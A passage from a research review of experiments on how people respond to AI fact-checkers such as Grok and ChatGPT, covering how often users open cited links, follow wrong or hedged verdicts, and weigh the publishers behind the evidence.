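Grok gave verdicts much more often than evidence. Only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10% gave a verdict with no evidence. Some of the 30% mentioned an organisation or a newspaper without linking to it, so in at least 70% of cases the user had no source to open. To check the verdict, they would have had to search for a source or ask Grok again.

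Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, reproduce a conversation in which a user did ask again. The user asked about the side effects of thimerosal, a vaccine preservative, and Grok based its answer partly on data from the CDC, the US public health agency. Two questions later, the user asked whether the CDC was a reliable source, and Grok replied that the agency had a strong record but wasn't flawless. The user considered the source, which many people don't do, but asked the same system that gave the original answer to judge it.

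### What happens after Grok replies

Most AI replies on social media get little response that researchers can see. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' data had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, so it may have reached few people besides the person who asked. Migliarini and colleagues compared Grok with humans replying in the same threads and estimated that Grok's posts got 8% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies. Fewer replies could mean that Grok settled the argument or that people ignored it.

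Posts that users ask Grok about seldom receive another correction. On X's Community Notes system, volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and a note appears publicly if enough raters with different views find it helpful. In Wack and Warren's data, only 3.3% of the posts that users asked Grok about received a visible note. These notes typically appeared more than seven hours after the first request to Grok.

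Indicator reports that a working paper by Zhou and Hou found fewer Community Notes, and fewer requests for them, after Grok's launch than earlier trends predicted. This suggests but can't prove that Grok is replacing notes. If it is, people on X will see more verdicts and fewer links, because the form for writing a note includes source links, while most Grok answers name no source.

Grok's verdicts probably affect what people believe. In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 people in the US, AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses differed by political party. Participants were asked to read the fact-checks, so the results may not apply to people scrolling past them.

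Whether people should be persuaded depends on how often Grok is right. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite a later version of the paper with 188 posts, in which the gap was much smaller (57.9% against 59.3%). All of these figures are for 2025 versions of Grok.

None of these studies measured whether anyone opened a link. Their data from X include the text of posts and counts of views, likes and replies, but not clicks on links. Wack and Warren also state that they didn't observe whether users accepted Grok's answers. Users typically post nothing after receiving a reply, but this doesn't show that they believed it without checking, because someone who opened three articles and then closed the app would also have posted nothing.

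### Why the rates are so far apart

The rates for links, and the one for Warren and colleagues' built-in documents, each count something different:

| Study | Setting | Sample | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Excerpts on the same page as the verdict | 208 crowdworkers | People who opened both documents for all eight claims | 64% |
| Kim and colleagues, experiment | Links under a prepared answer | 308 US adults | Answers with links (1,232) where the person clicked at least one | 26% |
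| Kim and colleagues, think-aloud sessions | Links in live ChatGPT answers | 16 people on video calls | Cases where ChatGPT gave sources (47) and the person checked them | 64% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | References in nine chatbots | 12 students | Clicks on references; denominator not defined | 12% for ChatGPT, the highest |
| Pew Research Center | Links in Google's AI summaries | 900 US adults | Visits to pages with a summary that led to a click on a cited source | 1% |
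| Reuters Institute, 2025 | Links in AI search answers | People in six countries who had seen such answers | People who say they always or often click | 33% |
| GIJN, on the 2026 survey | Links in chatbot answers | People who use chatbots for news | People who say they always or often click | 42% |
| Wack and Warren | Grok's replies on X | 47,899 requests | Link-opening not measured | None |

Differences in how the studies counted explain only part of the gap. The fairest comparison is the share of people who never opened anything, which was 3 out of 208 in Warren and colleagues' experiment and 189 out of 308 in Kim and colleagues'. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study had eight claims on which to open something, rather than four, but this can't explain such a large difference.

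Effort probably explains a lot of it. The links in Kim and colleagues' study led to whole websites rather than short excerpts, so people had to find the relevant passage themselves, and those who clicked took about twice as long per question. Participants earned $3.75 whether or not they got the answers right, so clicking lowered their hourly pay. But Shi and colleagues' participants spent a lot of time on articles that opened in a new tab, so having to open one doesn't always put people off.

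The instructions also differed. Warren and colleagues' task encouraged people to check the AI, whereas Kim and colleagues asked people to answer a question, which they could do by copying Theta's answer. Think-aloud sessions run by Kim and colleagues suggest that the situation affects how often people check sources. In these sessions, 16 people talked through their reasoning on a video call while using ChatGPT, and they checked the sources in 64% of the cases where it gave any. Having a researcher watching probably made them more careful. ChatGPT also often gave sources only when asked, and people who have just asked for a source are likely to look at it.

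Ouyang and Narechania's results fit this explanation less well, because the students in their study rarely clicked the links even though they were told to judge accuracy. This may be because the questions were easy. People who are told to assess an answer read the sources only if they think they need them to do it.

Stakes are the hardest factor to assess because none of these studies varied them. Nothing depended on getting the population of Brazil right, and little depends on most Google searches. People who ask about a health rumour or a political scandal may care much more, which could make them read more carefully or stop at the first answer they like.

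People who ask a chatbot to check a news claim at home probably open links at a higher rate than Google's 1%, because they have at least expressed a doubt. The rate may well be lower than Kim and colleagues' 26%, because nobody is paying or watching them. This is a guess from studies of other situations. Chatbot companies could replace it with a measurement by counting link clicks in conversations where users ask whether a claim is true.

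## Do people follow true, false and unsure verdicts even when these are wrong?

People often follow wrong verdicts. In each of the main experiments, wrong verdicts moved some people towards the wrong answer, and in one, wrong answers from an AI roughly halved the share of people who got a question right. People who already hold an opinion are harder to sway, but they also ignore many right verdicts. Unsure verdicts have less predictable effects, lowering trust in false headlines in one experiment and raising belief in them in another.

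### A tool with wrong stance labels

Some of the earliest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues. In the first of their three experiments, 113 online workers judged five claims. These included the Ebola claim and another false claim, that the golfer Tiger Woods was serving a suspension for failing a drug test. Everyone saw the headlines and publishers of the articles the tool had found. About half also saw the tool's labels for each article's stance and each publisher's reputation. Participants rated each claim on a five-point scale, then saw the tool's verdict and could change their rating.

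The stance labels were right about 70% of the time overall, but the errors were concentrated in a few claims. The labels were wrong 80% of the time for the Tiger Woods claim and 90% of the time for the Ebola claim, but always right for the two true claims. The training data contained many articles about Woods that supported a different claim, and the classifier seems to have learned to associate the words "Tiger Woods" with support. It therefore labelled articles that denied the story as supporting it.

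On both of these false claims, people who saw the labels made larger errors on average than people who saw only headlines and publishers. On one of the true claims, they made smaller errors. In a statistical model of all five claims, each wrong label raised people's error by 0.076 on the model's scale, and each right label lowered it by 0.053. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that wrong labels increased error more than right labels reduced it, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The experiment is better evidence that people followed the labels, whether right or wrong.

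All participants could read the headlines, so they had a chance to notice when a label contradicted one. They couldn't open the articles because this experiment used screenshots. They earned a fixed $1.25, and copying the tool's labels was the quickest way to finish. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have done this, but think only a small minority did.

### Correcting the tool with sliders

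In the second experiment, 58 of the 109 participants could correct the tool by moving sliders for reputation and stance. The other 51 saw the same screen but couldn't change anything. The researchers told both groups that the model was only about 70% accurate. The task was a game in which participants answered true or false, stated their confidence, and won or lost up to 20 points. Someone who was 75% confident won 15 points if right and lost 15 if wrong. The correct answer then appeared on the screen.

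People with sliders did better on the three claims where the tool was less accurate. Across all five claims, they earned an average of 1.7 points more per claim than people without sliders. If sliders made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in six, so the benefit is uncertain. The abstract's statement that participants were often able to improve on wrong predictions by interacting with them is stronger than this result supports.

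The sliders may also have harmed some users' judgments, since people who can adjust the evidence can also move away from a correct verdict. On the two claims where the tool was already right, the typical score was about the same in both groups, but the weaker scorers in the slider group did worse than the weaker scorers in the other group.

It isn't clear that moving the sliders was what helped. In the slider group, 79% used them on the first claim, 59% on the second and about 45% on the others, but those who used them scored no better than those who didn't. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the slider group learned to question the tool after it did badly on the first claim. The other group also saw the correct answers, so anything extra the slider group learned would have to come from watching the verdict change as the sliders moved. People who check a rumour with a chatbot usually don't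 learn this way, because nobody tells them soon afterwards that the verdict was wrong.

Users who read the sources can also reach the wrong verdict. One participant commented that they had followed the links for one claim, become "100% sure it was true", and then learned that the answer was "false". The researchers think this was the claim that the police officer leading the investigation into the Charlie Hebdo attack had killed himself. None of the tool's articles contradicted it, but the journalists who built the dataset had classed it as false because the reports were exaggerated.

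### ChatGPT's verdicts on 40 headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested a general chatbot on a much larger sample in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. In January 2023 they asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, whether each of 40 political headlines was likely to be true. They showed screenshots of the answers to people in the US, so participants had a verdict and an explanation but no articles to open.

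Of the 2,159 people in the final sample, roughly half said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. The researchers divided each half into four groups. One saw only the headlines, another saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, a third could click a button to reveal the answer, and the last saw fact-checks written by people.

ChatGPT labelled 21 of the 40 headlines correctly and did much better on false headlines than on true ones. It labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it labelled three true and four false, and was unsure about 13.

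People who saw these answers were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who saw only the headlines. Their discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. But belief in true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points.

These two effects account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points of lost discernment. The fact-checker wrongly labeled four of the 20 true headlines "false", and the 12.75-point drop in belief in those four lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. It labeled two of the 20 false headlines "unsure", and the 9.12-point rise in belief in those two raised average belief in false headlines by about 0.9 points. The correct verdicts didn't offset this loss because none of them changed belief much.

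The fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points, but they can't be compared cleanly with ChatGPT's. The human fact-checks were always right, while barely half of ChatGPT's verdicts were. The human fact-checks also opened with a plain statement that the claim was true or false, and commented on the publisher's reliability. DeVerna and colleagues collected this group's answers in 2024, a year after the others, so these participants had an extra year to learn which stories were true. The 18-point gain shows that clear, correct verdicts can improve discernment, whoever writes them.

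Almost all of that gain came from greater belief in true headlines. Neither the human fact-checks nor ChatGPT's correct "false" verdicts did much to reduce belief in false headlines. It seems odd that people would follow a wrong "false" verdict but not a correct one. Perhaps the people who already believed the false headlines were unusually hard to persuade.

The way the researchers screened out careless participants may also have made all the verdicts look less effective than they were. They told everyone that one headline would say the sky is yellow, and asked them to answer "yes" to it. Between 54% and 67% of people in the belief groups failed this check, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. But anyone who answered "yes" to every headline without reading would have passed, and would have appeared to believe false headlines whatever the verdict said.

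### People who chose to see the verdict

In the group that could press a button to see ChatGPT's answer, people rating whether they believed the headlines revealed it for an average of 21.6 of the 40, but few were close to that average. Across the belief and sharing versions of the experiment, about half of the participants revealed an average of 36.7 answers, and the other half an average of 7.5. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found a similar split in who clicked links to sources, whereas the participants here were opening a verdict.

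When ChatGPT correctly said that a headline was false, people who chose to see the answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. This doesn't by itself show that the fact-check misled them, because people who chose to see the answer may already have been more likely to believe the headline.

The comparison can't show that, because people chose which fact-checks to open. Somebody who already believes a headline may open the fact-check hoping for confirmation, see "false", and still believe the headline. Somebody who finds the headline absurd has no reason to open it. People who believe more headlines would then also open more fact-checks, even if the fact-checks had no effect. A habit of saying yes could produce the same pattern, since a person who opens every fact-check may also agree with every headline.

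We can check this by comparing the randomly assigned groups. People revealed the answers for a little over half of the headlines. If revealing an answer really raised belief in false headlines by 29 points, the group with the button should have believed them about 16 points more often than the group that saw only headlines. DeVerna and colleagues ran a regression and found a difference of half a point. So the 29 points must come almost entirely from who opened the answers and when.

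People who chose to see ChatGPT's answers were about 17 points less likely to believe true headlines that it called false. A habit of saying yes to headlines would not produce this drop. It is close to the 12.75-point drop among people who had to see the answers, so part of it is probably an effect of the verdict and not just of who chose to see it.

### Chatbots that search the web

Current AI fact-checkers can look up the news, which ChatGPT could not do in early 2023, so it is a poor guide to them. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested chatbots built on GPT-5.1 with live web search, some using left-leaning news sites and others using right-leaning ones. Each chatbot began its answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and was instructed to cite at least three sources.

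Across two studies, 705 people in the US each rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. They had to send at least one message per headline and could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked. In the first study everyone used both kinds of chatbot, and in the second each person chose one.

These chatbots were right much more often than the old ChatGPT. They correctly labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones, depending on the study and the chatbot. The table compares the effects of their verdicts with the effects in the earlier experiment.

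| Headline and verdict | Belief, DeVerna and colleagues (percentage points) | Trust, He and colleagues, study 1 (five-point scale) | Trust, He and colleagues, study 2 (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headline, "true" | No clear change | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, "false" | −12.75 | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, unsure | No clear change | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, "false" | No clear change | −0.78 | −0.85 |
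| False headline, "true" | Never occurred | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False headline, unsure | +9.12 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a right one raised it. For false headlines, a wrong "true" verdict had less effect than a right "false" one, raising trust by 0.27 to 0.45 points, while the right verdict lowered it by about 0.8. People may have recognised some of the errors. But the errors weren't randomly distributed across headlines, and the false headlines that chatbots labelled true may have been ones that people already found plausible, which would leave less room for trust to rise.

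The main weakness of the design is that no group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so it's hard to say how much of each change the chatbot caused. People may think again when they see a headline a second time, or feel that the researchers expect them to change their answer.

In *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking*, Park and colleagues (2021) had 11,145 young American adults rate an unproven rumour twice. Even those who saw no fact-check between the two ratings moved towards the middle of the scale. A similar drift in the chatbot studies would lower trust in headlines that people initially trusted and raise it in headlines they initially distrusted, even without a verdict.

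Other evidence suggests that the lack of a control group is a small problem. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss conspiracy theories with a chatbot. They also left out a control group, because in earlier studies of this kind, people who talked to the AI about an unrelated topic showed essentially no change in belief.

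Comparing verdicts avoids most of the difficulty, because drift should affect headlines of the same kind in roughly the same way. In the first study, trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 after a right verdict and fell by 0.96 after a wrong one. That difference of almost 1.9 points on a 1 to 5 scale is too large to be explained by seeing the headlines a second time. For false headlines, the difference was about 1.2 points. The headlines with wrong verdicts may have differed from the others in other ways, but that is unlikely to explain changes in opposite directions in both studies.

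The numbers also help to explain why the newer chatbots helped people and ChatGPT didn't. Suppose a chatbot labels 80% of true headlines correctly and the rest incorrectly. If its verdicts changed trust as much as in the first study, average trust in true headlines would rise by 0.8 × 0.93 − 0.2 × 0.96, or about 0.55 points. At 50% accuracy, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out. ChatGPT labelled only 15% of the true headlines correctly in the 2023 test, so it was unlikely to increase trust in true news even if people had followed its verdicts.

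He and colleagues offer three reasons for the different results. Their chatbots were set up for fact-checking and could search the web, their headlines were all recent, and participants could ask questions instead of looking at a screenshot. The studies also measured different things, and a person can trust a headline somewhat more without switching from "no" to "yes".

It's unclear what the citations contributed, because the paper doesn't report how often participants hovered over or clicked them. Hovering showed the article's title, date and a summary, and participants could also watch the list of sources grow while the chatbot searched. Someone who trusted a true headline less after a wrong "false" verdict may have read three misleading summaries, or only the verdict at the start of the answer.

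### Hedged answers

Many chatbots qualify their answers instead of just saying "true" or "false". In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such hedges protect people from errors. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most had help from a fictional AI search engine. Its answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and half were wrong. Participants could also use any other resource, including web searches.

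One group saw no AI answers, which gives an unusually clear measure of over-reliance. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without it were right 64.7% of the time, while people who saw its unhedged answers were right only 33.0% of the time. On the questions it got right, its answers raised accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5%. Overall, people did worse with the AI than without it, but this AI was wrong on half the questions, and few real systems are wrong that often.

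The AI's wrong answers probably did harm partly because people stopped searching for themselves. People without the AI reported using their own web searches for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw the AI's unhedged answers. Searching would often have led people to the right answer, since those without the AI got most of these questions right.

Two other groups saw hedges on a random half of the answers. One group saw personal hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". When the AI answer was wrong, personal hedges raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, and impersonal hedges raised it from 32.8% to 48.0%. Even with a hedge, people did considerably worse than they would have done with no AI answer.

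Hedges also made people doubt correct answers. When the AI was right, people's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.2% with personal hedges and from 94.8% to 83.1% with impersonal ones. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable because the hedges appeared at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. The loss would be smaller if a system hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong.

Kim, Liao and colleagues conclude that personal hedges, such as "I'm not sure", work better than impersonal ones. People who saw personal hedges agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who never saw a hedge, and the group with impersonal hedges was in between. But the difference in agreement between hedged and unhedged answers was larger for the impersonal wording. Perhaps reading "I'm not sure" every other time made people warier of the AI in general, including when its answers sounded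 confident.

The exact wording of an answer can greatly affect whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives reliance rates for dozens of phrases that a chatbot might put before an answer. People relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These rates vary far more than agreement did in the medical experiment, where the hedged answers came with a full paragraph and links.

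### People who already have an opinion

Many people have some idea whether a news story is true before they ask a chatbot, and this affects how often they follow its verdict. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets in which people made decisions with and without advice from an AI. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and judging news headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time.

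People mostly kept to their own judgement. They switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and they disagreed with it, and in 20% of cases where it was wrong and they were right. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they rejected about two-thirds of the corrections they needed, so in this sense under-reliance was more common than over-reliance.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found a much higher rate of over-reliance in an experiment with trivia questions, where people agreed with 78% of wrong answers that had neither links nor explanations. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 20%, which covers only cases where people gave up a right answer. The 78% includes people who would have been wrong anyway, and the questions were chosen because few people knew the answer.

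The medical experiment allows a rough comparison on equal terms. On the questions the AI got wrong, people were right 64.7% of the time without it and 33.0% of the time with it. If its wrong answers never helped anyone, about half of the people who would have been right on their own ended up wrong, which is still well above 20%. These people saw the AI's answer at the start and most then did no search of their own, so they weren't giving up an opinion they had already formed.

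This suggests that people are most likely to follow a wrong verdict about news when they know little about the story. A voter who has followed a scandal for weeks will probably resist a chatbot's wrong verdict about it, and may also resist a correct one. The same voter has little basis for doubting a wrong verdict about an election in a country they know nothing about.

### What people take "unsure" to mean

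An unsure verdict can mislead users, even though it can't be wrong in the way that "true" or "false" can. Users could take it as a reason to look further, as a mild form of "false", or as a sign that the claim may be true, and there is some evidence for each.

Researchers who build fact-checkers usually hope that an unsure verdict will prompt people to look further. Shi and colleagues found that people looked longer at claims classed as unsure. Hedges had a similar effect in the medical experiment, where first-person hedges raised the share of answers for which people said they had done their own web search from 23% to 34%. Clicks on the AI's own links didn't rise, so the people who looked further seem to have gone elsewhere.

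Kim, Liao and colleagues also asked people why they thought the AI expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 people who had seen hedges, 102 thought it couldn't answer the question properly, for example because it had found conflicting information. Only five said that it was encouraging them to check. Others thought it was trying to appear human or to avoid blame, and people who think a hedge is just there to avoid blame have little reason to act on it.

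Searching for more information doesn't always help, either. Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* summarises experiments by Aslett and colleagues, who encouraged some people to search online when judging news stories less than 48 hours old. Those people were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true than people who weren't encouraged to search. The researchers link this to "data voids", topics on which a search mostly turns up unreliable sites that repeat the story. Fact-checkers are also most likely to give an unsure verdict on new rumours, so sending users to search could make them more likely to believe a false one.

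Park and colleagues provide the best evidence that people read "unsure" as a mild "false". They showed people one of several invented verdicts on a rumour that Snopes had classed as unproven. "Lack of Evidence" lowered belief by 0.21 points on a five-point scale compared with no verdict, about as much as "Mostly False" did. "Mixed Evidence" (fact-checkers' opinions covered the whole range) and "Divided Evidence" (they were sharply split between true and false) made no clear difference. People seem to have treated a lack of evidence as a reason to doubt a claim, but not disagreement among fact-checkers.

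The results from He and colleagues mostly fit this reading. An "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines by roughly 0.5 and 0.7 points in the two studies. For true headlines, it lowered trust in one study and raised it slightly in the other. The chatbots labelled most headlines correctly, so they can't have given this verdict often, and the averages may depend on a few headlines.

Only DeVerna and colleagues found that an unsure verdict made people believe false headlines more. Their 9-point rise comes from only two headlines, so something particular to those stories could explain it. The wording may also have contributed, because ChatGPT's unsure answers often described the event as possible but added that ChatGPT had no information on whether it had happened. Readers could easily remember only the first part.

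In that experiment, it would have been sensible to treat "unsure" as a sign that a headline was true. Of the 15 headlines ChatGPT was unsure about, 13 (87%) were true, compared with 50% of all the headlines. Participants probably didn't work this out, because belief in those 13 headlines barely changed.

Whether "unsure" counts for or against a claim therefore depends on why the fact-checker is unsure. The old ChatGPT couldn't search the web and knew nothing about recent events, so its uncertainty about a new story mostly showed that the story was new. This affected the true headlines more because they tended to be more recent. A chatbot's uncertainty is more informative when it has searched the news and found nothing. If there were a case of Ebola in Kansas City, a hospital, a health agency or a local newspaper would almost certainly have reported it, so a thorough search that finds no report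 is a good reason to doubt the claim. The same result would be much weaker evidence against a claim about something only a few people could know, such as a remark in a private meeting. If the chatbot is unsure because reliable sources contradict each other, the user has to read them or wait.

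## Do users weigh who published the evidence?

Users notice publishers' names, and many will choose a fact-checker by the news outlets it draws on. There is much less evidence that they look into publishers they don't know. Citations also make people trust an answer more, even when they haven't seen which websites the citations lead to.

Users can weigh a publisher in three ways. They can notice and react to a name, such as that of a newspaper they like. They can use a rating that the tool supplies, such as the reputations in Shi and colleagues' fact-checker. Or they can investigate the publisher themselves, for example by searching for who owns it. Only investigating adds information beyond what the user and the tool's makers already think of the publisher.

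The eye-tracking results cover the first two, since participants looked most at the headlines, then at reputations and publishers' names. But those results don't show whether a name or a rating changed anyone's mind. The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues don't settle this either, because they tested reputations and stance labels together.

### How professionals treat sources

Professional fact-checkers offer a standard of comparison. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed 10 fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents. Each interviewee described how they had handled a recent claim. Two of the three researchers later worked on the experiment with documents on the page.

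These fact-checkers tried not to rely on news publishers at all and looked for primary sources, such as a court document, an official statement, a dataset, the original video or the person who made the claim. One from Poland said he would get migration statistics from migration officials, not from a newspaper that quotes them. A Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation".

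They then judged the document itself, asking whether a dataset covered the right period, whether its method was sound, and whether somebody had already reworked the numbers. If no document answered the question, they contacted an expert. Colleagues and editors reviewed the result, and the published article linked to the evidence so that readers could repeat each step.

Fact-checkers would also scrutinize the sources an AI cites. An American journalist said she would still click through to each one to make sure it supported what the AI had written. Another fact-checker wanted a tool to explain why a claim is doubtful by pointing to problems with a source, such as a report's author having often had papers retracted.

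Automated fact-checkers mostly rely on secondary sources such as news articles and Wikipedia, so their users have to judge which publishers to trust, a choice professionals try to avoid. With the Ebola claim, a user of Nguyen and colleagues' tool has to decide whether to believe the newspaper or the gossip sites. A professional would look for a statement from the hospital or the health department, and the newspaper's reputation would then hardly matter.

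In the interviews, ten people described how they work, and they may have made it sound more orderly than it is. Professionals are also paid to spend hours on a claim. Most users can't phone a health department about every rumour, so a publisher's reputation is often the best substitute they have for checking directly.

### Trusting citations without looking at them

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether the mere presence of citations raises trust. Each of 303 participants typed ten questions of their own into a website, which returned ChatGPT answers of up to three sentences with no citations, one or five, depending on the participant's group. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

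Some participants got relevant citations, and others got random web addresses left over from other people's questions. The researchers found the relevant citations by searching Google for ChatGPT's finished answer, so even those weren't the basis for the answer.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The publishers' reputations can explain very little of this increase, because most participants never saw who the publishers were. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (about 10%).

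Five citations didn't raise trust much more than one did, but 58% of people shown five hovered over at least one during the experiment, compared with 25% of people shown one.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, by about 0.13 points in their regression, compared with 0.39 for relevant ones. This difference is odd because the two kinds looked identical until someone hovered over them. If people hovered over a tenth of the answers, their trust in those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points to explain the difference. Yet answers with random citations that people had hovered over scored 7.55, about half a point below the average for all answers with citations.

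The people who got random citations may have been a little less trusting to begin with. The regression treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes chance differences between groups look more reliable than they are. This also makes the overall effect of citations less certain, but other research supports that effect. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomised experiment with a representative US sample, found that links and citations raised trust even when they were incorrect or made up. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also found that links made people more confident in wrong answers.

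People who hovered over a citation tended to trust the answer less. As in the experiment with documents on the page, though, they may have doubted the answer before they hovered. Checking a random citation didn't lower people's trust in the answers that followed, even though the citation could lead to an irrelevant website.

It is also unclear how much the publisher matters to people who can see it. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) analysed real conversations in which users of AI search tools from three companies indicated which answers they preferred. Users tended to prefer longer answers, but the kinds of news outlets cited had no statistically significant connection with their preferences. The tools mostly cited high-quality outlets, so users may have had few chances to react to low-quality ones.

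### Guessing at sources without names

When a tool doesn't show who published the evidence, people look for other signs of quality. Warren and colleagues left out publishers' names in their experiment, and some participants wrote that they "found it difficult to fully trust" the evidence. Participants most often used statistics to judge its quality instead.

One participant wrote that they usually sided with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources". Nothing in the documents indicated whether their sources were respectable, so the participant must have inferred that they were, probably from the numbers.

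Readers can't reliably tell who wrote a document from the statistics in it. For example, the tea bag document with the figures on plastic came from a company that sells plastic-free tea bags. If participants had seen the publisher's name, they could at least have looked it up.

These comments show that people care about sources when they are asked to assess evidence without the publishers' names, but they don't show how people would have used the names. Someone who complains that the name is missing might use it to look up the publisher, or might only want to see a familiar newspaper and stop reading.

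### Choosing a chatbot by its news outlets

The clearest evidence that people react to publishers' names comes from the second study by He and colleagues, in which participants chose one of two chatbots to check eight political headlines. The researchers listed examples of the outlets each chatbot used, without calling either one liberal or conservative. One list included The Guardian, MSNBC and Mother Jones, and the other included Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax.

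People mostly chose the chatbot closer to their own politics. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Moderates preferred the left-leaning chatbot by 75.4% to 24.6%.

In a sense, these people were evaluating sources. They had little to go on except the names, and someone who thinks Fox News is more honest than MSNBC has a reason to choose the chatbot that uses Fox News. But liberals and conservatives can't both be right about which chatbot is more accurate. The left-leaning one did slightly better in both studies, though participants had no way of knowing this when they chose. It labelled 88–91% of true headlines correctly, compared with 80–86% for the other.

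Politics doesn't fully explain which chatbot people chose, because moderates should then have split more evenly. Perhaps they thought the outlets on the left-leaning list were more reliable, or just knew them better. Some liberals may have chosen the chatbot with that list for the same reasons, and more than a third of conservatives chose it too.

Choosing a chatbot from one's own side can even be a good way to test a claim. If a chatbot that relies on conservative outlets says that a damaging story about a Democrat is false, a conservative has a strong reason to believe the verdict, since those outlets had little to gain from clearing the Democrat. The same chatbot is a weaker check on a story that conservatives want to be true. Participants had to use one chatbot for all eight headlines, so the study can't show whether they would have switched chatbots depending on the story.

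The chatbot's politics had little effect on whether people followed its verdicts. In the first study, where everyone used both chatbots, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot shared the participant's politics, but the researchers call the difference negligible. They found no difference for false headlines.

There was one exception. When a true headline favoured the other side, and participants saw the chatbot as on that side too, its verdict of "true" raised their trust less. This is sensible, because a left-leaning chatbot that confirms good news for Democrats provides weaker evidence than a neutral one. It is also one of the few signs in these studies that people adjust how much they rely on a verdict according to its source.

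Otherwise, people seem to have cared about the outlets when choosing a chatbot but much less when reading its answers. Both chatbots had to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible, so their evidence may have differed less than the lists of outlets did.

### Trusting the checker

People also have opinions about the fact-checker itself, whatever evidence it uses. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 US adults simulated social media posts with a label saying a fact-checker had found them false. The fact-checker was an AI for some participants and a human for others. The label either referred to evidence that contradicted the post, pointed to suspicious wording, or gave no explanation.

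People trusted neither kind of fact-checker more overall. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, they trusted AI more for spotting signs in a post's language, and humans more for piecing together evidence from several sources. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the common beliefs that machines are objective and precise, which raises trust, and that they lack human judgement, which lowers it. People were more likely to think of the second belief when the AI based its label on evidence, even though they understood that method better than the one based on wording.

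Most current AI fact-checkers search for articles and compare them, a job that people in this experiment thought humans did better. This doubt could lead users to check the articles themselves, but the experiment measured trust in the fact-checker, not whether people looked at the evidence. Sundar, one of the researchers, thinks that people underestimate AI at this job and that it can be much better than humans at sifting through evidence from many sources.

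### Looking up a publisher

There is little evidence on how often people investigate publishers. The most direct comes from *I Started to Actually Develop Confidence* (Khatiwada, Syed and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people, mostly young adults, read six news articles in a lab. Half of the participants had a browser dashboard that showed each article's publisher, the publisher's political leaning and how emotional the language was. The dashboard gives no verdict on whether a claim is true, so it isn't an AI fact-checker, but fact-checkers could show the same information.

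People with the dashboard did more lateral reading. In the 92 usable screen recordings, the researchers counted these actions:

| Action | True articles, with dashboard | True articles, without | False articles, with dashboard | False articles, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a new tab to fact-check | 29 | 13 | 29 | 17 |
| Looked into the publisher's credibility | 21 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

Users showed extra interest in publishers only on the true articles. This may be because the pop-up warnings and highlighted words that came with the dashboard appeared only on the false ones. Readers of one false article saw a message that its site, Dunning-Kruger-Times.com, was not a well-known or established news source. That gave them less reason to look the site up, so they may have relied on the tool's judgement instead of investigating the site themselves. The counts are small, though, and each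 column covers only three articles.

Even with the dashboard, most people didn't investigate most publishers. In the recordings, people who had the dashboard read true articles roughly 140 times and checked a publisher's credibility 21 times.

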